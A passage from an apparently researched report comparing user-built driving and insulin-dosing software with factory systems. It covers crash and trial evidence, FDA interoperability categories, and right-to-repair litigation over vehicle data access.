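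The drivers' behaviour is the third unknown. Police or court papers attribute the Louisiana crash to a drugged driver and the Missouri crash to a sleeping one, but neither account rules out the software as a cause. 汽车商业评论 argues that the danger with openpilot is less blind faith than trust that grows faster than users' understanding of its limits. A driver can have hours of smooth lane-keeping without learning how the system responds to a parked police car. The monitoring camera may add to that trust if drivers expect it to wake them. Such trust is a plausible cause of crashes like these, but the public evidence does not show that it caused any of the five.

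comma gave no comment when reporters asked about the investigation. NHTSA's ten newest investigations on 2 December 2026, which it opened between 23 October and 19 November, include nothing further on comma, so the case appears to be still at its first stage.

NHTSA has treated factory systems similarly. According to an NHTSA closing document, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a supervised driving feature, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis. Five crashes are therefore a normal number for opening an investigation, although Tesla's feature was available on far more cars.

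### Unlocked features and disabled safeguards

Owners can also change how a car drives without installing a new driving program. In October 2026, South Korean police referred 80 Tesla owners to prosecutors for unlocking a driving feature that was restricted on their cars. Press reports conflict on whether police arrested them, and police reportedly knew of no resulting crashes. Tesla launched its supervised Full Self-Driving in South Korea in November 2025 for US-built cars only, but most Teslas sold there are built in China.

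These owners unlocked a feature that the manufacturer wrote, so their case is weak evidence about software written by outsiders. It shows that owners will override a restriction when they believe the car can already do more. Such a restriction may exist because a regulator has not approved the feature or because the manufacturer has not tested it on that version of the car, and owners usually can't tell which.

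The lack of a known crash is also weak evidence of safety, because 80 cars don't cover enough distance. If each owner had driven 5,000 miles with the feature on, the group would have covered 400,000 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. At that rate, the group would average 0.8 crashes and have about a 45% chance of having none. Even at twice that rate, it would have about a 20% chance of having none.

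Another kind of modification leaves the driving feature unchanged but interferes with the system that monitors the driver. Autopilot Buddy, a product for Tesla owners advertised as a "nag reduction device", stopped the car from warning drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. In June 2018 NHTSA sent its distributor a cease-and-desist letter and told the company to end US sales within days.

NHTSA's letter about Autopilot Buddy was much firmer than the request for information that comma received in 2016. The difference is reasonable, because the Comma One might have been safe and NHTSA needed evidence to find out. Autopilot Buddy's only use on the road was to remove a safeguard, so the agency didn't need a count of crashes before acting.

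Tesla's factory driver monitoring was weak even when nobody interfered with it. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in which it had reviewed 956 crashes. It found that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, which "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes" (The Washington Times, 2024). Tesla had by then issued a recall to strengthen the monitoring, and NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked.

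### Pollution from altered engine firmware

Engine tuning has been common for much longer than add-on driving software and has probably done more harm. In November 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that over about a decade, owners had disabled or removed the emissions controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks, around 15% of those originally certified with such controls. Owners typically alter the engine software and also remove exhaust-cleaning parts, so software is only part of the cause.

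The agency calculated that these trucks would emit more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, along with about 5,000 tons of soot. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, which aggravate asthma and heart disease and shorten lives. Crash reports do not include this harm, which falls on people who have no connection with the trucks.

A comparison with Volkswagen gives a rough estimate of the deaths. The company admitted in 2015 that its factory software had reduced pollution during official tests and allowed much more on the road. The environmental engineer Steven Barrett and his colleagues calculated that 482,000 of its US cars had released about 36,700 tonnes of excess nitrogen oxides by 2015, causing around 59 early deaths. The pickups' lifetime excess is about 14 times as large, so they would cause roughly 800 early deaths if each tonne did the same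 damage.

That figure could easily be several times too high or too low. Barrett and his colleagues gave a wide range around their estimate, and a truck's pollution harms fewer people on an empty rural road than in a city. Even a tenth of the figure would far exceed the three deaths in the comma investigation, though it covers hundreds of thousands of trucks over their whole lives, and those three deaths involved a much smaller fleet.

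Volkswagen's emissions fraud weakens the case for giving manufacturers sole control of vehicle software. The company controlled its engine firmware and used that control to deceive the regulator. University researchers in West Virginia helped to expose the fraud by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. The record supports emissions limits that neither owners nor manufacturers can secretly remove, and testing by someone independent of both.

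### The same kind of crash in a factory system

Ford's BlueCruise is a factory-fitted Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera monitors their attention. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, and three people died. The NTSB published its report on both crashes in March 2026.

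The Ford crashes closely resemble the comma cases. Each system is linked to two known fatal crashes and three deaths, and each uses a camera to monitor the driver. Police accused the drivers in the Philadelphia and Louisiana crashes of being under the influence. The NTSB's concerns included the limitations of Ford's driver monitoring, and driver monitoring is also a central question in the Missouri crash.

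In January 2025, NHTSA, which was running its own investigation of BlueCruise, wrote that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects, such as stopped vehicles, when the car was traveling at 62 mph or above. The aim was to avoid braking for things that were not there. Although Ford has far more money and test tracks than comma, engineers at both companies face this trade-off.

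Ford was slow to learn of both crashes, although manufacturers say that their control lets them find faults quickly. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports describes these delays in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, citing the NTSB's report. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up that collection to report crashes.

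A carmaker that knows about a fault still has an advantage because it can send every car the same correction, though the correction may not work. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, updated its whole fleet by 17 November 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy after finding that most of the reported incidents happened after the update. Waymo could at least be sure which software its cars were running, but comma cannot be sure of this for a device running a fork.

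Carmaker approval is also a poor guide to how well a system drives. In 2020 Consumer Reports rated the Comma Two, an earlier comma device, above every carmaker's system it had assessed. The score covered qualities such as lane-keeping, ease of use and driver monitoring. It did not measure crashes, so it does not offset the five that NHTSA is examining, but it suggests the product is more than a hobby project.

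### How a crash enters the official record

Most US figures on driver-assistance crashes come from the Standing General Order, a legal order that NHTSA issued on 29 June 2021. The original version covered crashes on public roads in which a Level 2 system had been in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had to report such a crash if it led to a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag or a towed vehicle, or if it involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

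The 30-second window stops companies from leaving out crashes in which the system handed back control just before impact. But it also includes crashes in which the driver switched the system off 20 seconds earlier and then made an ordinary mistake. A report under the order therefore does not show that the software caused the crash.

The reports depend on what each company knows. Ford learned of its two fatal crashes late and by chance, and Honda, not comma, supplied the account of the Missouri crash. A fork has no company to file reports. Its users may also have turned off data collection, or comma may have banned them from its servers, so crashes involving forks are probably more likely to go unrecorded.

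Companies also classify their own systems, sometimes wrongly. NHTSA found that some had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. Its charts now sort crashes by the type of system the reporting company said was engaged. The same crash can also appear in several versions of a report, so anyone adding up the figures has to remove the duplicates.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, has argued that these reports are not enough by themselves to judge how safe driver assistance is. Its members sell these systems and so have an interest in making this argument, but it is correct. The reports alone cannot show that either comma's system or Ford's is unsafe.

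### Why the counts cannot rank the systems

The table below divides crashes and deaths by the number of cars or devices. The Ford row uses the roughly 129,000 Mach-E cars that NHTSA's investigation covered, and the Tesla rows use the roughly two million cars in its 2023 recall. The last row includes only crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, which are the closest match to the comma cases.

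| System | Cars or devices | Crashes | Deaths | Crashes per 10,000 | Deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma devices | 30,000 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Ford BlueCruise, fatal crashes only | 129,000 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tesla Autopilot, all crashes reviewed | 2 million | 956 | 29 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Tesla Autopilot, frontal crashes only | 2 million | 211 | 14 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

NHTSA's figures are a poor basis for comparing the safety of comma and Autopilot, because the agency collected them for different purposes. It reviewed Autopilot crashes of every kind over more than five years, whereas the comma list contains only collisions with slow or stopped vehicles, and the three whose dates are public all happened within a year. In these figures, comma has far more deaths per car, but Autopilot has almost three times as many crashes per car.

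A fairer measure divides crashes by the distance that each system drove:

crash rate = crashes while engaged ÷ miles driven while engaged

Comma's fatal crash count and mileage are both uncertain. The company claims about 414 million miles in total. If openpilot drove 56% of them, the share the company reported earlier, it drove about 232 million miles. Two fatal crashes over that distance would be a rate of 0.9 per 100 million miles, compared with roughly 1.2 for all driving in the United States.

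That comparison slightly favours comma, but the data are too limited to support any conclusion. With only two crashes, chance alone allows a true rate from about 0.1 to 3.1, or from far safer than average to far more dangerous. The count leaves out any fatal crash that NHTSA doesn't know of or that did not involve a slow or stopped vehicle, so the real number could be higher. It could also be lower if openpilot was not engaged in one of the two. The mileage covers comma's entire history, including older devices that are outside the investigation.

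Motorways have fewer fatal crashes per mile than ordinary roads, which have junctions, pedestrians and oncoming traffic. BlueCruise works hands-free only on mapped motorways, whereas openpilot can also operate on ordinary roads. This difference could reverse their ranking even if both companies published exact mileages.

Some invented figures show how. Suppose a factory system drives only on motorways and has 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. An add-on system has 0.4 on motorways, so it is the safer of the two there. Its owners, however, do half their assisted driving on ordinary roads, where its rate is 1.2. Its overall rate is:

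0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8

The add-on therefore looks 60% more dangerous than the factory system, although it is 20% safer on the roads that both use. The same effect makes a motorway-only system look safer than it is in comparisons with human drivers, because the national average includes ordinary roads, where the system never drives.

The drivers differ too. People who fit their own device may be enthusiasts who know its weak points well, or they may be more willing to take risks. Someone who buys a Ford may use BlueCruise only because it came with the car. Level 2 crashes usually involve failures by both the driver and the software, so a difference between the drivers could be mistaken for a difference between the programs.

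A useful comparison would need the miles driven with each software version engaged, broken down by road type, and the crashes reported above the same level of severity. Because openpilot uploads some driving data by default, comma is better placed than most companies to publish these figures for its official software. For forks, it would first have to identify which version each device runs, including devices whose owners have turned uploads off.

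## User-built insulin dosing: trials, overdoses and an approved version

Insulin dosing is much easier to study than driving. A dose changes glucose sensor readings within hours, so a few months of data from about a hundred people can show whether a dosing program works.

Studies of these programs mostly report time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Many also report HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. The main safety outcome is severe hypoglycaemia, when glucose falls so low that the person needs someone else's help.

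### The 2022 trial

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the most important test so far, a randomised trial with 48 children and 49 adults. Dana Lewis, the second author, co-founded OpenAPS, and the Health Research Council of New Zealand funded the work.

The researchers gave 44 of the participants a modified version of AndroidAPS that ran the standard OpenAPS dosing program with a Dexcom G6 sensor and a pump that was not yet on sale. The other 53 also wore a sensor and a pump but had no automated dosing. Everyone knew which treatment they had.

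In the open-source group, average time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% by the last two weeks of the 24-week trial. In the comparison group it fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours 21 minutes a day. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 9.2 points, or more than two hours a day. Children gained about as much as adults. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or diabetic ketoacidosis. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

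The evidence of benefit is therefore strong. The evidence of safety is thinner, because 44 people over 24 weeks add up to only about 20 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for a year). When a study records no events at all, a rule of thumb gives the highest rate that chance could still plausibly hide:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ person-years

Here that is 3 ÷ 20, or about 15 severe lows a year for every 100 users.

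The trial also differed from ordinary use. The investigators chose one version of the software, one pump and one sensor, and participants had support from trial staff. People who build a system at home choose their own parts and settings, decide when to install updates, and look for help online. The trial tested the dosing program well, but not the mistakes people make when they put a system together alone. It also compared automated dosing with manual dosing, so it does not show how the open-source program performs against a commercial one.

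### Loop users at home

A larger study, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, followed 558 Americans, aged 1 to 71, for their first six months on the Loop app. They set it up themselves with the community's instructions, and the researchers gave no guidance on how to use it, so conditions were closer to everyday use.

Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, and HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.5%. The researchers confirmed no cases of ketoacidosis, but they confirmed 51 severe episodes of low blood sugar among 35 people, a rate of 18.7 per 100 person-years. Five of these involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed one of the 51 to Loop, and that person stayed conscious. At that rate of one event in roughly 270 person-years, a trial the size of Burnside and colleagues' would have had only about a 7% chance of seeing a severe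 episode caused by Loop.

Before starting Loop, the same people had reported severe lows at a rate of 181 per 100 person-years, almost ten times the rate while using it. Loop can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the study had no control group. Participants also counted their earlier lows from memory, whereas the researchers reviewed each later one and kept only those that met a strict definition.

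The earlier figure also depended on 29 participants, about 5%, who each reported three or more severe lows in those three months and together accounted for about two thirds of the total. People often try a new treatment after an unusually bad spell, and many of them would have had a better few months anyway.

The comparison group in the 2022 trial shows how much such figures depend on who takes part and how researchers count. Its 53 members, who had no automation, had no severe lows in 24 weeks. At the rate the Loop users reported for themselves beforehand, the group would have had about 44 severe lows.

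The rate of 18.7 is higher than trials of commercial systems have reported. The Loop researchers suggest this is because weekly text messages prompted participants to report more, they had no clinical supervision, and they were at higher risk to begin with. Some of the commercial trials had excluded anyone with a recent severe low.

The study probably also missed some people who had a bad experience. The researchers left out 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they had sent little or no data. Another 62 stopped sending data partway through, and nobody knows whether they had given up on Loop.

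The participants were also well-off. Among those who stated their income, 70% had a household income of at least $100,000. The 33 Loop participants from households earning under $50,000 seemed to benefit as much as the rest, but the group was small. Users elsewhere are also unrepresentative. In *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients*, a Brazilian study, 76% of adults using AndroidAPS had completed higher education, compared with 50% of adults without automated delivery.

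### Newer studies

Most patients choosing a system today would compare an open-source one with a commercial automated one. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, reviewed the records of 198 young people in British Columbia. A clinic had built and supported open-source systems for 143 of them, and the other 55 used Tandem's commercial system.

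Time in range was nearly the same in the two groups throughout. HbA1c was half a percentage point lower in the open-source group after a year, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant at 18 months. One person in each group had severe hypoglycemia, and nobody had ketoacidosis.

Hejla and colleagues call the open-source systems non-inferior, a stronger claim than their data support. By 18 months they had HbA1c results for only 14 of the 143 open-source users. They also included only people who had used their system for at least six months, so anyone who stopped sooner, for example after a frightening episode of low blood sugar, is missing from both groups.

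Some users of open-source systems no longer tell the program about each meal, as commercial systems still expect them to. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this practice. In the CLOSE-IT trial, adults used AndroidAPS with meal entries for 12 weeks, and then half of them stopped entering meals for another 12. Those who stopped ended with their glucose in the target range 66% of the time, compared with 69% for those who continued, a difference small enough to count as no worse under the trial's criteria. The results are preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

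Companies are catching up with user-built systems. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes an early trial of MiniMed Vivera, a new commercial algorithm, in 24 adults. Their glucose was in range 82% of the time when they entered every meal and 74% when they entered none. Their diabetes was unusually well controlled at the start, so people with higher glucose may do worse.

A small circle of researchers produced much of this work. Lewis and Martin de Bock co-wrote both the 2022 trial and the 2026 review, and Tidepool, the non-profit that was turning Loop into a regulated product, had a co-author on the Loop study. Such overlap is normal in a young field and would not change what a sensor records, but it makes independent research more valuable, including the British Columbia study, despite that study's gaps.

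### The overdose behind the 2019 warning

The FDA's May 2019 warning followed one patient's overdose. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), the patient had an approved glucose sensor but used an unauthorised device to convert its signal into a glucose value. MD+DI's *FDA slams use of unauthorized diabetes management devices* adds that an unauthorised dosing system then delivered the insulin.

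The system therefore had two unapproved parts. A dosing program that receives a falsely high glucose value will order too much insulin even if its code has no errors. The caps in OpenAPS would limit the excess dose but would not detect the false reading. This problem could not have arisen in the 2022 trial, because it used a standard Dexcom sensor. The overdose is good evidence that untested combinations are dangerous, but weak evidence against the dosing programs themselves.

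AJMC, a US managed-care journal, reported that several well-known developers answered the warning with a statement on Twitter. An accident rate would have been a more telling reply, but nobody could calculate one. The Loop researchers estimated up to 9,000 Loop users in early 2020 from orders for a radio bridge the app needed. Hejla and colleagues cite only 3,262 people who had reported using any open-source system by March 2024, and Downs puts the total in the tens of thousands.

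Approved devices appear in far more incident reports than home-built systems. Consumer Reports found almost 400 deaths and 66,000 injuries linked to common diabetes devices in the FDA's database between January 2019 and July 2020. But millions of people use those devices, and a report does not prove that the device caused the harm. Manufacturers, unlike the volunteers behind a home-built system, must also report serious incidents to the FDA. Comparing one overdose with 66,000 injuries is therefore a poor way to judge which is safer.

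### Advice to clinicians

The warning left doctors in an awkward position, because their patients were using these systems anyway. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, who included staff of the device makers Roche and Dexcom, pointed out in *Open source automated insulin delivery* (2019) that nobody had defined the legal or risk framework for such devices.

In November 2021 more than 40 health professionals and legal experts published an international consensus, Braune, Lal, Petruželková and colleagues' *Open-source automated insulin delivery*. They concluded that clinicians should support patients who choose these systems, agree realistic goals with them and minimise the risk of low blood sugar, according to Healio's *Consensus group* (2021). They also said clinicians should promptly report harm to regulators, which would partly make up for the lack of a manufacturer. The group did not recommend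 open-source systems over commercial ones for everyone, as AJMC's *New guidelines offer advice for clinicians as open source automated insulin grows* noted.

AusDoc's *International panel offers consensus guidance for loopers* reported that nine professional organisations, including the International Diabetes Federation, had endorsed the document, but Australia's main diabetes bodies had not. Hejla and colleagues write that the American and European diabetes associations now advise professionals to support patients who choose these systems.

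That support still depends on the individual doctor. Companies usually train clinicians on their own products, as Lal and colleagues observe, so few clinicians learn to adjust an open-source one.

### Clearing the parts separately

The FDA had meanwhile been developing a way to approve such systems one part at a time. A company can submit a sensor, a pump or a dosing program by itself if it is designed to work with parts from the other two categories (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023, *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance*).

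| FDA category | What the part does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor (iCGM) | Measures glucose and passes the value on | FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus, Eversense 365 |
| Interoperable automated glycemic controller (iAGC) | Calculates the insulin dose | Tandem's Control-IQ, Tidepool Loop |
| Alternate controller enabled (ACE) pump | Delivers insulin on command from a separate dosing program | The pumps in twiist and the iLet |

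A company that makes both an insulin pump and its dosing software may still submit them to the FDA separately. Beta Bionics did so with the iLet, and the FDA reviewed the pump and software as two products, according to Pharmafocus' *FDA approves new insulin pump and algorithm software*.

Reviewing sensors, pumps and dosing programs separately saves the FDA work. With three sensors, four pumps and five dosing programs, reviewing every combination would take 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 reviews, but reviewing each part takes 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. When a sensor maker updates its product, the FDA does not have to reassess every pump and program that works with it.

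The parts are still not freely interchangeable. The FDA sets conditions for how a pump communicates with other devices but does not require it to work with all of them. Downey and colleagues found that, in practice, each part had clearance only for use with named products. In the invented market, somebody would have to check up to 15 pairings of program and sensor and 20 of program and pump, or 35 in total, which is fewer than 60 but more than 12.

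This approach answers the manufacturers' objection that an outsider cannot know which test results a change affects. The conditions on each category list the important assumptions, so a developer can write a dosing program without the pump maker's private files.

### Tidepool Loop

Howard Look, whose child has type 1 diabetes, founded Tidepool in 2013. In 2018 the non-profit set out to turn the volunteers' Loop app into a regulated product that anyone could download from Apple's App Store. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes.

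Tidepool used the 510(k) route, with Control-IQ as the existing product for comparison. This route usually needs no clinical studies, but when the FDA authorised Control-IQ through a different process for new kinds of device, it required later programs of the same type to supply clinical evidence. Tidepool submitted results from the observational study of Loop users. It also reports doing hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests.

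The app then had clearance but no compatible pump. Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their plan for one, and Insulet put its resources into its own Omnipod 5, according to DiabetesWise, a guide to diabetes devices. Medtronic and Insulet already sold systems with their own dosing software, so they had little commercial reason to help a rival program.

A newcomer, Sequel Med Tech, solved the problem by launching twiist in the US in mid-2025, a pump with a built-in dosing program based on Tidepool Loop. At first it worked with only one sensor, according to Close Concerns' *Sequel Med Tech and Senseonics expand US availability of twiist integration*, but the American Diabetes Association now lists three compatible sensors. The volunteers' algorithm reached ordinary patients ten years after the first version of Loop, although in one company's pump and not as the widely compatible app that Tidepool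 had planned.

*A "twiist" of Fate*, a post on the diabetes technology blog Diabettech, estimates 2,000 to 5,000 active users in December 2025. In October 2026 the FDA extended twiist's clearance to adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Bellini reports that in a 13-week trial of 307 such adults, average time in range rose from 57% to 73% and nobody had a severe low. Those are before-and-after figures, so part of the gain may come from the extra attention people get in a trial.

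Diabeloop (2026), a French company, announced that its own FDA-cleared dosing program would also run on twiist, the pump that uses Tidepool's program, with a US launch planned for 2027. Diabettech took this as a sign that Sequel was moving away from the community's algorithm. With both programs available, a patient could change the dosing program without changing the pump, as the FDA's categories were meant to allow.

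### What approval added and what users lost

A company is now responsible for the combination of pump, sensor and program, and doctors can prescribe the product without learning how to build it. Patients don't have to compile an app or find an old pump. Bellini expects the type 2 clearance to make insurance coverage easier too.

In return, users gave up much of their control. Tidepool's code is public and anyone may copy it, but a change that could affect the safety of the cleared product needs a new FDA submission first. Volunteers working on the home-built app can release a change as soon as they think it is ready. The FDA requirement is a loss for users who need an unusual setting, though the dispute over undertested iAPS updates showed why some users would welcome it.

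The approved version also excludes some people. The Loop study included children as young as one, but the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop only for people aged six and older, so a parent who wants the program for a toddler still has to build it. Sequel tells people not to use twiist if they have difficulty seeing or hearing, or cannot count carbohydrates adequately.

Other countries may not approve Tidepool Loop. Downey and colleagues think EU rules would probably put it in the highest risk class, and they warn that the work of satisfying several regulators may discourage open-source developers from seeking approval at all.

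### Whether it would work for other machines

User-built insulin dosing relies on devices that need to exchange very little data. A sensor sends a glucose value every few minutes, and the program calculates a small dose. A driving program needs a continuous stream of images and sends commands far more often, in a format that differs between car models and that carmakers rarely publish.

A regulator could still create an equivalent of the ACE pump for driving, a car that accepts steering and braking requests from outside programs within published limits enforced by its own firmware. Such a car would give bystanders protection that openpilot's removable limiter does not. The driving program would then need its own clearance, and the comparison with insulin is weakest on this point.

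Burnside and colleagues needed 97 people and 24 weeks to show a benefit. The US averages about 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so by the same rule of three, a driving program would need about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is safer than average. By comma's figures, openpilot has driven roughly 232 million miles in total. A regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as track tests with stopped vehicles, and accept that good results there might not carry over to the road.

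Industrial controllers look more suitable in one respect, because an app usually only has to send the control program a target value, such as a speed or temperature. But a workshop's saw line may be the only one of its kind, so few suppliers would pay for a formal review of software that fits one machine.

Tidepool's experience also shows that a regulatory category is useless until a manufacturer builds for it. Tidepool's program had no pump to run on for more than two years after it was cleared, even though diabetes charities and the FDA wanted parts that work together. Carmakers that charge a subscription for their own driver assistance have no more reason to let a competitor in than Medtronic or Insulet did, so a law would probably have to require them to.

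## Repair law and whether software locks serve safety

Lawmakers have already forced some manufacturers to give outsiders access to their machines, mostly for repair. Thirteen US states had passed repair laws by July 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's survey *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026). Many of these laws deal with software locks that stop owners and independent workshops from reading fault codes, fitting parts or resetting a machine after a repair. Manufacturers usually defend these locks on safety grounds, but the locks also send customers to the manufacturers' own dealers.

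### Repair and modification

Repair returns a machine to its manufacturer's specifications, while modification makes it behave differently. The FDA draws this distinction for medical devices, calling work that restores a device to its original specifications "servicing." Anyone who significantly changes a device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is "remanufacturing" it and takes on a manufacturer's legal duties.

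The best argument for manufacturer control, that an outside change can invalidate test results, hardly applies to a proper repair. A car with new brake pads of the original type stops in the distance its manufacturer measured, and it is safer than the same car with worn pads.

But many repairs now need the same access to the car's computers as a modification would. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), a report by three repair campaigners, describes mechanics who have to connect a computer to the car just to release an electronic parking brake. The car jobs below need progressively deeper access.

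| Job | What the workshop's tool has to do | Effect on how the car behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why a warning light is on | Read stored fault codes | None |
| Change the rear brake pads | Release the electronic parking brake while the car is parked | None once the job is finished |
| Replace a broken radar | Make the car accept the new part | None, if the part matches the old one |
| Replace a windscreen that has a camera behind it | Rewrite the camera's alignment settings | Restores lane centring, or misdirects it if the settings are wrong |
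| Install different steering firmware | Replace the control unit's code | Changes it |

A lock on reading fault codes has almost no safety value, because reading them doesn't move any part of the car, but a lock on replacing steering firmware has a lot, for the reasons manufacturers give for signing firmware. Camera alignment is the hardest case because it is an ordinary repair, yet a mistake could make the car drift towards the edge of its lane. Most of the workshops that Wiens and colleagues surveyed lacked the brand-specific equipment for this work, so removing the lock would not by itself let them do it well.

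Software faults make repair even harder to distinguish from modification. Fixing a bug makes the machine work as its maker promised, but it also changes the maker's code. According to Hong, after Fisker's bankruptcy the owners' association supplied parts, maintenance guides and new features for the cars. New features are not repairs, but the owners needed the same access for both.

### The Massachusetts vehicle-data law

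Massachusetts has had the longest legal fight over whether repair access endangers drivers. In 2014 carmakers agreed to give independent workshops across the US the same diagnostic information and tools that their dealers get. The agreement excluded telematics, the data that a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer.

In November 2020 Massachusetts voters approved a law on access to car data. From model year 2022, it requires any car with telematics to have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" that gives owners, and the workshops they choose, direct access to the car's mechanical data. The law also lets them send commands to the car's components where a repair requires it.

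The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, sued that year. It argued that no such platform existed, and that carmakers could not obey both the state law and the federal Safety Act, which forbids them to sell cars they know are defective. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, at first agreed with the carmakers. On 13 June 2023 it told 22 of them that open remote access would let a criminal, in the US or abroad, interfere with the steering, acceleration or braking of many cars at once. It cited the 2015 Jeep recall as an example of a defect that allowed this kind of interference, and concluded that federal law overrode the state's. It also objected to some carmakers' plan to avoid the state law by switching off telematics, because the connection can help emergency services after a crash and delivers some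 recall repairs.

Ten weeks later, on 22 August, NHTSA accepted a narrower version, saying that federal law would allow carmakers to give workshops wireless access from close to the car, for example over Bluetooth. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office confirmed the same day that this was one way to comply with the state law. NHTSA still objected to open long-range access, but said its concern did not rest on a belief that independent workshops, or owners doing their own repairs, necessarily posed a greater cybersecurity risk than dealers or manufacturers.

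Limiting wireless access to short range greatly reduces how many cars one attacker can reach. A criminal who needed five minutes per car within Bluetooth range and worked eight hours a day would reach 96 cars a day, and would take about 40 years to reach the 1.4 million vehicles in the Jeep recall. The limit does much less to protect a driver who has been singled out, because the attacker only has to park nearby. Short-range access therefore still needs a check on who is connecting.

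Some members of Congress thought the compromise unfair. In a letter that December, published by the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2023), they pointed out that NHTSA let carmakers keep remote access while treating the same access for independent workshops as a risk. This difference matters commercially because a dealer can see a fault remotely and contact the owner, while an independent workshop has to wait for the car to arrive. One mechanic told Wiens and colleagues that with the data he could order the parts before calling the customer.

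That mechanic needs to read data but doesn't need to send commands remotely. A one-way feed of fault codes to a workshop the owner chooses would remove most of the competitive disadvantage without creating the danger NHTSA described. At the trial, an expert named Bort testified that he would have no problem with a law limited to the telematics data needed to diagnose, maintain and repair cars. The Auto Care Association, which represents the independent trade, quoted him in a letter to NHTSA and described him as one of the carmakers' own experts.

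The carmakers lost the first round in February 2025. Judge Denise Casper ruled that the Alliance lacked standing to sue and had not proved that the state law obstructed federal law, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). Casper did not find that open access is safe. The Alliance told WBUR (2025) that the decision would create security risks for customers.

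The appeal judges were more sympathetic to the carmakers at a hearing on 3 February 2026. The state had argued that a carmaker could comply by disabling telematics, as two had done. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) reports that one judge said she was "troubled" by that result. The Auto Care Association's *Massachusetts Right to Repair* says the Alliance conceded that its members could safely comply with the law as the lower court had read it. Bigelow, a lawyer, mentions no concession and reports that the Alliance still argued that the law in effect bars carmakers from controlling access.

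The court suggested mediation, but the state refused on 25 February, saying the attorney general had no power to amend the law. The judges had still not ruled in late August (Bigelow and Wilson, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*, 2026). The law is in force in the meantime, but the Auto Care Association's top lawyer told Ratchet+Wrench that the litigation had a "chilling effect" on enforcement (*Catching Up on Right to Repair*, 2026).

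### Maine and the federal REPAIR Act

Maine voters passed a similar law in 2023 with 84% in favour. In January 2026 Governor Janet Mills vetoed a bill that, as she described it, would have let carmakers dictate how workshops get the data. In April she signed a milder one, which sets up a commission to oversee compliance and gives carmakers until 1 September 2027 to provide the access platform. The Alliance is challenging this law too, and in August it told the court that it would file a revised complaint by 2 October.

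The REPAIR Act, introduced in Congress in February 2025, would have given owners and their chosen workshops the same access to vehicle data as dealers, including wireless access. By early 2026 it had 44 sponsors from both parties in the House and eight in the Senate. In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a reduced version into a wider bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. That version omits wireless data and would turn the carmakers' voluntary agreements into law, enforced by the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency.

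Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. If the reduced version passes, workshops will have a legal right to the data that most of them already get through a cable, but access to wireless data would still depend on state laws that carmakers are fighting in court.

Carmakers and two repair-trade groups have a rival proposal, the SAFE Repair Act, which no member of Congress had introduced by February 2026. It would require sellers of used cars to disclose earlier repairs and alterations, so a buyer could also learn that a previous owner had changed the software.

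### John Deere

Large tractors and combine harvesters can crush or maim people, and their software controls when they run. In January 2025 the FTC and two states sued Deere & Company, alleging that it had monopolised repairs of its large farm machines. Deere supplied its dealers with a fully functional diagnostic program but withheld it from farmers and independent mechanics.

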